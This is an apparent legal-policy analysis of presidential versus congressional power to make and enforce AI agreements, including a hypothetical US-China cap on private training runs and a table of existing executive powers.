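**Voluntary arrangements** need no statute. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to block a release. By early October the leaders of six major technology companies had signed a separate voluntary accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions*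 (Conner, 2026) described the administration's later framework as "de facto" licensing. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not easily judge what legal power, if any, supported it.

The executive branch has limited an industry by persuasion before. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld an arrangement in which foreign steel producers had promised the executive branch to restrict their sales to the United States. The court accepted it because the promises were unenforceable. A dissenting judge thought it was a real trade agreement that bypassed the procedures Congress had set. A president could ask AI companies for similar promises, but a company that broke one would face no legal penalty.

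### A binding promise to cap private training runs

Suppose a president signs an agreement with China under which each country "shall ensure" that no private company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement exempts the armed forces, so section 2573(b) probably does not apply. An American company already has 100,000 H100 chips in Texas, which could reach the limit in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent.

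| What the president wants to do | Is there power to do it now? |
|---|---|
| Refuse licences to export advanced chips | Yes |
| Block imports of new chips | Possibly, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat |
| Require developers to report large training runs | Probably, if the relevant parts of the Defense Production Act are in force |
| Ask developers to stay below the cap | Yes, but they can refuse |
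| Forbid the Texas company to exceed the cap | Probably not without a new act |
| Fine or prosecute the company if it does | Not without a new act |
| Send foreign inspectors into its data centre against its wishes | Not without a new act |

If the company refused to stop, it would probably not be violating any American law. The president could threaten its government contracts or export licences, but the company might sue. Meanwhile, the United States would be breaking its promise to China.

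The president could reduce this risk by promising less. An agreement to restrict chip exports and exchange reports on training runs would rely mainly on existing powers. Alternatively, the agreement could delay the cap until each country had passed the laws it needed. That would be safer, but it would give Congress the vote the president had hoped to avoid.

### How one act of Congress could do everything

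Congress could solve all these problems in a single act. One section could approve the agreement with China, which would authorize the president to make it and count as "further affirmative legislation" under section 2573(b). Another could prohibit private training runs above the cap, set penalties and provide for inspections. Congress regularly does this for trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, it used legislation to approve and implement all 16 free trade agreements that the United States made between 1985 and 2020.

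The act would need to approve the agreement expressly, because a domestic prohibition alone would not authorise a promise to China. If the agreement also limited the armed forces, Congress should approve that part too. The agreement would then satisfy the ban whether or not a large AI model is an armament.

Whether section 2573(b) applies makes little practical difference for a cap on private companies, since the president would almost certainly need a new law to enforce the cap anyway. It matters much more for limits on the government's own forces. As commander in chief, a president can usually order the Pentagon not to train a large model or use a particular weapon, unless Congress has required otherwise. If section 2573(b) does not cover such a limit, the president might be able to agree to it with China and carry it out without a vote in Congress.
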